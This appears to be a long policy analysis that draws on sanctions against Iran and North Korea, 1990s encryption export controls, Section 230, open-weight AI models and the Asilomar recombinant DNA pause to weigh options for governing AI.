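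Governments often combine sanctions and export controls. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years as a sanction for breaching an export control. In October 2019 the United States used an export control as a sanction. It put SenseTime and other Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to named firms, because of their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

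The IAEA can inspect states but cannot punish them, so anyone who wants an AI agency modelled on it has to explain what would happen after inspectors found a breach. The usual response to nuclear breaches has been sanctions, which in Iran's case led to an agreement that later broke down.

### Iran, 2002 to 2015

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened after an Iranian opposition group revealed in 2002 that the government had been building nuclear facilities in secret. IAEA inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council. In December 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1737, which banned sales of sensitive nuclear and missile technology to Iran and set up a committee to oversee the sanctions. Each UN member had to enforce the sanctions through its own laws.

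The United States and the European Union added harsher measures, including secondary sanctions. Ordinary sanctions bind a country's own citizens and companies. With secondary sanctions, a government threatens foreign companies that deal with the target. Under a 2010 American law, a foreign bank that handled large transactions for blacklisted Iranian banks could lose its accounts at American banks, which it needed for nearly all dollar payments. Few banks took that risk. After the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half.

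In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, keep only a small stock and accept extensive inspections. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States also compromised, since the Security Council had originally demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether.

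The negotiators also agreed on a "snapback" procedure that prevented Russia or China from using a Security Council veto to protect Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto.

### The American withdrawal and the return of UN sanctions

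President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. His administration argued that it restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and ignored its missiles and its role in regional conflicts. IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying at the time. Iran continued to comply for about a year, then exceeded the limits step by step as American sanctions intensified.

European governments wanted to keep the deal, and the EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions. Most large companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a major gas project there, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. Secondary sanctions therefore worked very well on Iran's trading partners, but they did not produce the stricter agreement Trump wanted from Iran.

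By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA figure in AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*. At 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg. Iran would still have needed to enrich it further for a typical weapon. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since.

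France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise missile development. China and Russia reject the sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), both governments dispute the Europeans' right to use the procedure and maintain that all UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the deal was due to expire.

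China and Russia could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions on Iran from returning, but they have prevented the UN from supervising them. The sanctions committee works by consensus, so the two could block changes to the list of sanctioned people and companies and reject candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it. An American diplomat accused them of trying to "stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". Russia's ambassador replied that the panel had no legal basis. By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, as Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

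By then Iran and the United States were at war. American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, the two governments signed a memorandum in June. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the draft memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. In August Trump halted the talks and tightened both the sanctions and a naval blockade. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

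On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026). Iranian officials said that if their country could not export oil, nobody in the region would. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks were stalled in early December and both sides were still carrying out strikes.

The contrast between 2015 and the years after 2018 suggests that economic pain alone was not enough. Before 2015 a broad coalition applied the pressure, asked for limits that Iran could accept and offered relief in return. After 2018 the United States demanded much more, largely alone, and Iran had just seen an American president cancel the relief it had earned. Other things had also changed, including Iran's technical skill and its relations with Russia and China, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

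### North Korea

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. UN sanctions began within days and eventually covered most of the country's exports, but it tested five more devices by 2017. North Korea had little foreign trade to lose, and most of that was with China, which enforced the sanctions unevenly because it did not want its neighbour to collapse. North Korea's leaders also had good reason to think the bomb would protect them from an invasion.

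In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Russia was by then using North Korean shells in its war against Ukraine, so it had a reason to want less scrutiny. Several governments then set up a monitoring team outside the UN, and France has raised the possibility of doing the same for Iran.

### How often sanctions work

Much of the statistical evidence comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. In the 1990 edition of their study, they counted 40 successes among 115 uses of sanctions since 1914, or about 35 per cent. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), draws on 174 case studies. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer later reported success in a third of 224 episodes.

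They give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and count 9 or more as a success. A case therefore qualifies if the result was partly favourable (3) and sanctions contributed substantially (3), even if military force also contributed. Hufbauer calls these "tolerant standards".

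Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Indeterminate | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

Pape counted 5 successes in 115 cases of sanctions, or about 4 per cent. He expects little from sanctions because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, modern governments find substitutes for the goods they lose, and unpopular rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents.

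The largest group of disputed cases is the 18 that were settled by force, and how to count them depends on the research question. Pape asks whether sanctions work by themselves and leaves open whether they can make force more effective. If sanctions deserve some credit in all 18 cases, the total rises to 23 successes, or 20 per cent. Both counts may also miss governments that changed course early because they feared sanctions, since a threat that works quickly often leaves little record.

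Later estimates are closer to Hufbauer's figure than to Pape's. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) put the academic consensus on success rates at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, counting any meaningful change in behaviour as success, and about 20 per cent for most targeted ones. But Pape's stricter question matters more for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and neither could safely back up its sanctions with an attack on the other.

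### What followed breaches of five agreements

Wasil and colleagues studied five security agreements on dual-use technologies to find lessons for AI. For each, they described at least one case in which a state broke the rules or was accused of undermining them.

| Agreement | Conduct | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, with IAEA inspections | Iran's secret nuclear programme | UN sanctions and the 2015 deal |
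| New START, on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Russia stopped allowing inspections | An American accusation in January 2023; Russia suspended its participation the next month |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Suspension of some membership rights in 2021; Russian vetoes at the Security Council |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, on exports | Russia obstructed updates to the control lists | Other members introduced controls outside the arrangement |
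| Biological Weapons Convention | A secret Soviet programme with more than 50,000 staff | No detection by the convention's own procedures; a defector exposed it in 1989 |

Only Iran faced UN sanctions for its conduct. The Soviet Union and later Russia held a permanent seat on the Security Council, and Russia protected Syria. Wassenaar members could not expel Russia because they decide everything by consensus and have no procedure for expulsion. Russia did lose its seat on the executive council of the chemical weapons agency in a November 2023 election. The United States later accused Russian troops of using chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed its own sanctions, but neither the lost seat nor the sanctions did much to stop the war.

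The study covers only a few prominent cases, so it cannot measure how often states escape punishment. Not all of the cases involve a clear breach, since Wassenaar's rules allow any member to block a change. Still, the pattern is discouraging for AI because the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves.

### Could sanctions enforce limits on AI?

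Sanctions need a rule that someone can break. The Security Council could act against Iran because Iran had accepted inspections and concealed nuclear work from the inspectors. No treaty limits an AI model's capabilities or the compute used to train it. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no such limit. A government can impose sanctions under its own laws, as the United States did with SenseTime, but other governments have less reason to help enforce a rule they never accepted.

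Someone also has to discover the breach in time. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme and a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, both after years of secret work. AI developers' employees might report violations sooner, but a frontier training run may take only about 100 days. Sanctions work slowly by comparison. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but would take one to two years. Nearly nine years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal.

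A government runs or permits a nuclear programme, so it is usually clear who is responsible. Responsibility for harm done with AI may be much harder to assign. Suppose a company in one country publishes a model's weights, a programmer in a second removes the safeguards, and criminals in a third use the result to attack hospitals. Other governments could sanction the criminals if they identified them. No treaty yet defines the duties that would determine whether they should also punish the developer, or the government that allowed the release.

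Punishment also requires leverage. Iran needed dollars, foreign banks and customers for its oil, and the United States and Europe could restrict all three. American secondary sanctions could hurt a Chinese AI company that wanted foreign customers or investors, but China could retaliate by withholding minerals, as it has in response to chip controls. Few governments have much leverage over American developers, and Washington is unlikely to sanction its own companies for work it wants them to do. Sanctions would be much better at enforcing an agreement by the United States and China to restrain smaller states and firms than an agreement to restrain themselves.

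Sanctions work best when the target can end them by correcting the breach. Iran could ship uranium abroad, dilute it or remove centrifuges, and inspectors could check that it had. An AI developer could stop a training run or withdraw a model kept on its own servers. With an open-weight model, sanctions might punish the developer and discourage the next release, but they would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The target must also believe that compliance will bring relief, and the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 gave other governments a reason to doubt such promises.

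Sanctions resemble the policy of acting only on misuse, since both leave an actor alone until it has done something wrong. If the wrong is the release of dangerous weights, the response may come too late to prevent the harm. But a treaty can prohibit conduct at a much earlier stage than a law against fraud or murder does. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran for nuclear work that had not produced a bomb. An AI treaty could similarly treat an undeclared training run as a breach, so that governments could respond before anyone used the model. This would require a rule that applies before harm occurs, and sanctions would serve only to enforce it.

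### The proposal to deter rivals by sabotage

Some strategists would rather rely on the threat of sabotage than on an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), under which a state might respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence with covert interference or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroy its data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, and argues that such deterrence is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states could observe their rivals' progress reliably. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the line a state must not cross is unclear, and that sabotage might not stop a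 project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. RAND researchers called the threats "unilateral and coercive"; Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threats were a form of self-defence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Iran's experience supports the critics' concern about visibility, because the bombing of June 2025 damaged its nuclear programme and left inspectors unable to account for its most highly enriched uranium.

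## Encryption and the Internet: how the United States came to leave software free

Unlike sanctions and sabotage, which put pressure on another state, the encryption dispute of the 1990s set the US government against its own programmers and software companies. They wanted to publish and sell strong encryption, and the government wanted to keep it from spreading abroad. The government largely gave up in 2000. In the 1990s it had also chosen to regulate Internet businesses lightly. People who want AI left alone cite both decisions, while people who want it regulated cite what happened with social media.

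### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ 128-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine days, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken roughly 10²⁰ years.

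American law put encryption on the same list as tanks and missiles. Allied codebreakers had read German and Japanese messages during the Second World War, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want other governments to have codes it could not break.

In the 1970s academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with a user's published key, but only that user's private key can decrypt it. According to Vermeer, the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research, then warned a professional society that its symposium on cryptography would break the arms export rules. Congress held hearings after press reports of harassment. In 1979 the NSA began talking to universities, and the two sides agreed that some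 limited security review was legitimate. Vermeer credits this agreement for the early success of the controls.

The agreement failed once banks, shops and hospitals needed to send private data over the Internet. Companies could sell encryption of any strength in the United States, but from 1992 they could generally export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, decrypted a message protected by the weaker version in eight days, using spare time on his colleagues' computers.

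### PGP and the Clipper chip

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, released a free program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in June 1991. He wanted ordinary people to have encryption that governments could not break, and he hurried because a Senate bill urged communications companies to give the authorities readable copies of messages. A friend posted the program online, and copies soon appeared abroad. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write a stronger version the next year.

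In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging him or explaining their decision. By then MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book. The export rules did not restrict books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy, scan the pages and rebuild the program.

The Clinton administration looked for a compromise that would give Americans strong encryption without shutting out the police. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. Each chip had a permanent key, and a copy of that key would be split between two government agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial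 number, obtain both halves of the permanent key and decrypt the call.

The receiving chip was supposed to reject any call without a valid block. It checked a 16-bit code within the block, which had only 65,536 possible values. Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories showed in 1994 that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then go through with full-strength encryption, and police would find no usable key in the block.

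Blaze's discovery embarrassed the administration, but the chip was already unlikely to sell well. Foreign buyers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys the American government held, and Americans could buy other products. The chip soon disappeared from the market.

### How the controls ended

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised and its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. The government argued that code is a working device and that it was regulating what the device did. Bernstein replied that programmers use code to explain ideas to one another, so a licence requirement amounted to censorship before publication, which the First Amendment almost never permits.

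A district judge agreed with Bernstein, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed its rules before those judges could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not strike down the export rules.

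The political debate was also moving toward looser controls. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. That November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The government dropped this condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most buyers after a single review, and let people publish source code online if they notified officials.

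Free copying and foreign supply made it impossible to keep strong encryption from determined users. A George Washington University survey in 1999 found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. But the NSA had known about PGP for years without giving up on controls, so commercial pressure probably did more to change the policy. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift the controls. The government also risked losing its legal authority for the controls altogether if the courts ruled against it.

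Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, even though the people who most worried the security agencies could still get it. Several more years of weak encryption were valuable to an agency that intercepts ordinary traffic in bulk. But American firms lost market share, and many people in the industry stopped trusting the NSA.

The controls also damaged security long after they ended. Many websites and browsers still supported weak export keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force a connection to use one, then break the key with about $100 of rented computing.

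### Section 230 and the 1997 framework

The United States wrote lenient rules for Internet businesses while it was still fighting over encryption. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a customer's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Another court had earlier ruled for CompuServe, which did not review what its customers posted, so a company could reduce its legal risk by not moderating.

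Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to correct this. Since February 1996, it has barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A service may also remove material in good faith without becoming liable for what it leaves up. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal law or copyright claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

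The Clinton administration set out a broader policy in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* in July 1997. Ira Magaziner, an adviser to the president, led the work. The framework's principles were that the private sector should lead, that governments should "avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce", and that any necessary law should be predictable, simple and minimal. The administration also wanted a tariff-free Internet and preferred to let companies regulate themselves on privacy. But the framework still promoted encryption with recoverable keys.

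The government played a larger part in this policy than its admirers sometimes suggest. Vermeer writes that it funded and facilitated the early Internet. The Defense Department paid for the first research, and the National Science Foundation ran the main American network until 1995, when private companies took over. In 1998 Congress passed a law on children's privacy and another that set up a procedure for removing pirated material from websites.

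### How much credit the policy deserves

The United States went on to produce most of the world's largest Internet companies. In *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff argues that websites built on users' posts could hardly have grown as they did without Section 230. No company could check millions of posts a day as a newspaper checks its letters page. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), Anupam Chander compared American law with European and Asian law and concluded that American courts and legislators had given domestic companies an important advantage. Technology investors now use this record to argue for similar treatment of AI.

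Chander's comparison is suggestive, but the United States also had more venture capital, leading universities and a huge domestic market with one main language. The European Union adopted its own protection for hosting companies in 2000, provided they removed illegal material once they knew about it, yet Europe produced no rival to Google or Facebook. That condition may explain why, but the other American advantages are at least as good an explanation.

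Private control also limited what the government could do later. In Vermeer's example, the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that sets many of the Internet's technical standards, refused an American request to make lawful surveillance easier. He thinks earlier planning might have produced different trade-offs, but does not claim they would have been better.

### The evidence on social media

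At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act on social media when it needed to and should not repeat the mistake. Many politicians share this view, which rests on claims about teenagers' mental health, political division and violence. Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others.

Some of the best evidence on mental health comes from Facebook's first years. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not yet have it. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small effect. In an experiment by Allcott and co-authors (2020), people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections reported slightly higher well-being. They also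 held less polarised views on policy but knew less about the news.

These studies show cause and effect, but only for young adults on an early version of Facebook and for adults who left the site briefly. Most studies of teenagers find only that heavy users are less happy, and unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

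The psychologist Jonathan Haidt believes such studies miss the main harm. If a whole generation moves its social life online, a teenager who gives up her phone may be lonelier than before. An experiment that removes one person from a platform cannot measure this, so the small effects do not settle the question.

The evidence on politics is also mixed. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds, and after three months found no detectable change in polarisation. The clearest case of grave harm is Myanmar, where UN investigators found in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before and during the army's mass killings. Facebook admitted it had not done enough to prevent this. But investigators cannot say how many people would have died without Facebook.

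Blaming these harms on Section 230 is harder still. The First Amendment protects most hateful or misleading posts, so platforms would usually have won lawsuits over them even without it. The record better supports a warning that clear evidence can come late. Facebook had billions of users by the time researchers could measure its effects, and they still disagree about how large those effects are. A government that waits for clear evidence about AI may wait decades.

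Section 230 may not apply to much of AI. It protects a company from liability for what someone else wrote, but a chatbot composes its own answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this distinction during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, and Cox and Wyden have both said they did not mean to protect such output. AI companies may therefore face more liability for harm than social media companies did, even without a new law.

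### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models resemble PGP most closely, because neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability.

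On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day without a better release. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

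Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that open-weight models released since January had trailed the frontier by an average of four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in hacking ability in October. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests with secret questions. The longer figure could be closer to the truth, because developers may have tuned their models to the public tests. Even on that figure, open-weight models match the frontier in less than a year.

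As with encryption, foreign supply limits what the US government can do. An American ban on publishing weights would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo but left the stronger Chinese model available. Foreign competitors may also be using closed American models to improve their own. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training an earlier Kimi model on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

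Open models also have benefits that a ban would destroy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use them to diagnose disease in cassava plants without a phone signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares this work to its fight to stop one company from controlling access to the web. Mozilla has an obvious interest in the comparison, but these users do need models they can keep and adapt. Researchers also need open weights for some safety work.

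### Where AI differs from PGP

One programmer could write the encryption program PGP at home, but few companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, and each must decide whether to publish its weights. A government could require tests before publication, at least from developers in its jurisdiction. Governments had no comparable opportunity with encryption, because they could not have found every programmer able to write good encryption software.

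Running a large model also takes more than a home computer. The model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal can rent that many chips, but the rental company might notice what he is doing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so this obstacle is temporary.

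Developers can monitor and withdraw the models they host. A hosted model is more like a social network than like PGP, because one company runs the service and a court can give it orders. Monitoring will miss some abuse, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can still withdraw the model.

Commercial interests are also more divided in AI than they were in encryption. Almost the whole American software industry wanted to export strong encryption, but the leading American AI developers mostly want to keep their best weights secret because they make money by selling access. A rule requiring them to guard those weights would therefore meet less resistance than the encryption controls did, though companies that publish their models would still object to limits on release.

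It is unclear whether Bernstein's argument would protect a company that published its model's weights. Programmers can read source code and learn an idea from it, but no one can read the billions of numbers in a weights file that way. Researchers can still get information from a published file, though, and a judge might consider that enough to protect its publication.

### What RAND concludes

Vermeer concludes from the encryption case that policymakers should be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He also advises against policies that set national security against economic strength, because a strong technology industry is part of national security.

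He is equally cautious about using the Internet as a model. Its founders saw no serious danger to human safety, whereas people have worried about dangerous AI from the start. Those who want to govern AI through openness and voluntary standards would therefore have to explain how this approach would handle severe risks and rivals who do not share their norms. If AI turns out to pose little risk, he thinks governments should fund promising research, protect privacy and leave most other rules to the private sector.

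His warning about model weights is sound for those that are already public. It is less persuasive for weights on a company's own servers, because companies routinely protect valuable secrets, even if some leak. He also expects AI to pose larger security risks than encryption did, which strengthens the case for trying to control it, even if the controls only buy time.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to build in safeguards before release. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises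 tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect of removing the data. Its test gives a model a program's source code, a finished copy of the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the model must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 per cent. The released model was still much better at such tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

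Maier points out that this result is modest, and it leaves a highly capable hacking tool in public hands. Still, weakening the ability itself has an advantage over the ordinary safeguard of training a model to refuse, which leaves the ability in place and can be undone by anyone with the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that small models trained from the beginning without text on biological threats resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject later. Moonshot removed data only from later stages of training, so an attacker could probably restore the missing skill more easily.

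Moonshot does not want its open-weight models to be better at hacking than every model already available, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro was weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Both arguments have some merit, because attackers could already try to misuse the closed models and defenders had had time to use them.

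But a limit tied to the frontier rises with the frontier. If a closed model can break into a hospital's network, Moonshot's principle would allow the company to release a model with the same ability a few months later, without the monitoring that might have stopped an attacker using the closed one. The delay helps only if defenders have fixed their systems by then, and they are already under strain. In October 2026 a wave of critical flaws became public within weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the cyber risks of AI had begun to appear, though he saw the extra repair work as the system functioning properly. That month Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, could turn Firefox's published repairs into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

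Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match a closed Anthropic model from June on three new networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic can still restrict or withdraw its model, but Moonshot can no longer restrict or withdraw the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have downloaded.

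## Genetic engineering, medicines and reactors: showing safety before use

Because nobody can take back published model weights, some researchers want developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, or even before they train it. Governments already require evidence of safety from companies that want to sell a medicine or run a nuclear reactor, instead of relying only on liability after an injury. In the 1970s, genetic engineers imposed a similar burden on themselves before any accident happened.

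### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students hoped to grow the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment.

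Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. Berg led the academy's committee, which published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974) in July of that year. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The members acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

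In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for three and a half days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the voluntary moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. A few lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted to resume work without detailed restrictions. On the third evening a lawyer described the lawsuits that might follow an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up setting the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day.

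The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle, which was to match containment to the estimated risk.

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces spray |
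| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severe disease | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

They wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

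The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, it required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. This protection works even if someone leaves a laboratory door open. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro follows similar reasoning, although Moonshot weakened its model far less.

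The Asilomar scientists had planned to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more. At a meeting in 1977, experts concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and later exempted most experiments. Meanwhile, the public had joined the debate. Congress debated several bills and passed none, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977.

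None of the feared harms appeared, but nobody knew in 1974 that they wouldn't, so their absence does not prove the caution was a mistake. The original pause also lasted only about seven months, although the most dangerous experiments stayed on hold after Asilomar.

### Why the scientists could wait, and what they left out

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and most of those in the United States depended on NIH money, which the agency could withhold. Vermeer adds that the researchers shared norms and discussed only technical safety questions, on which they could agree.

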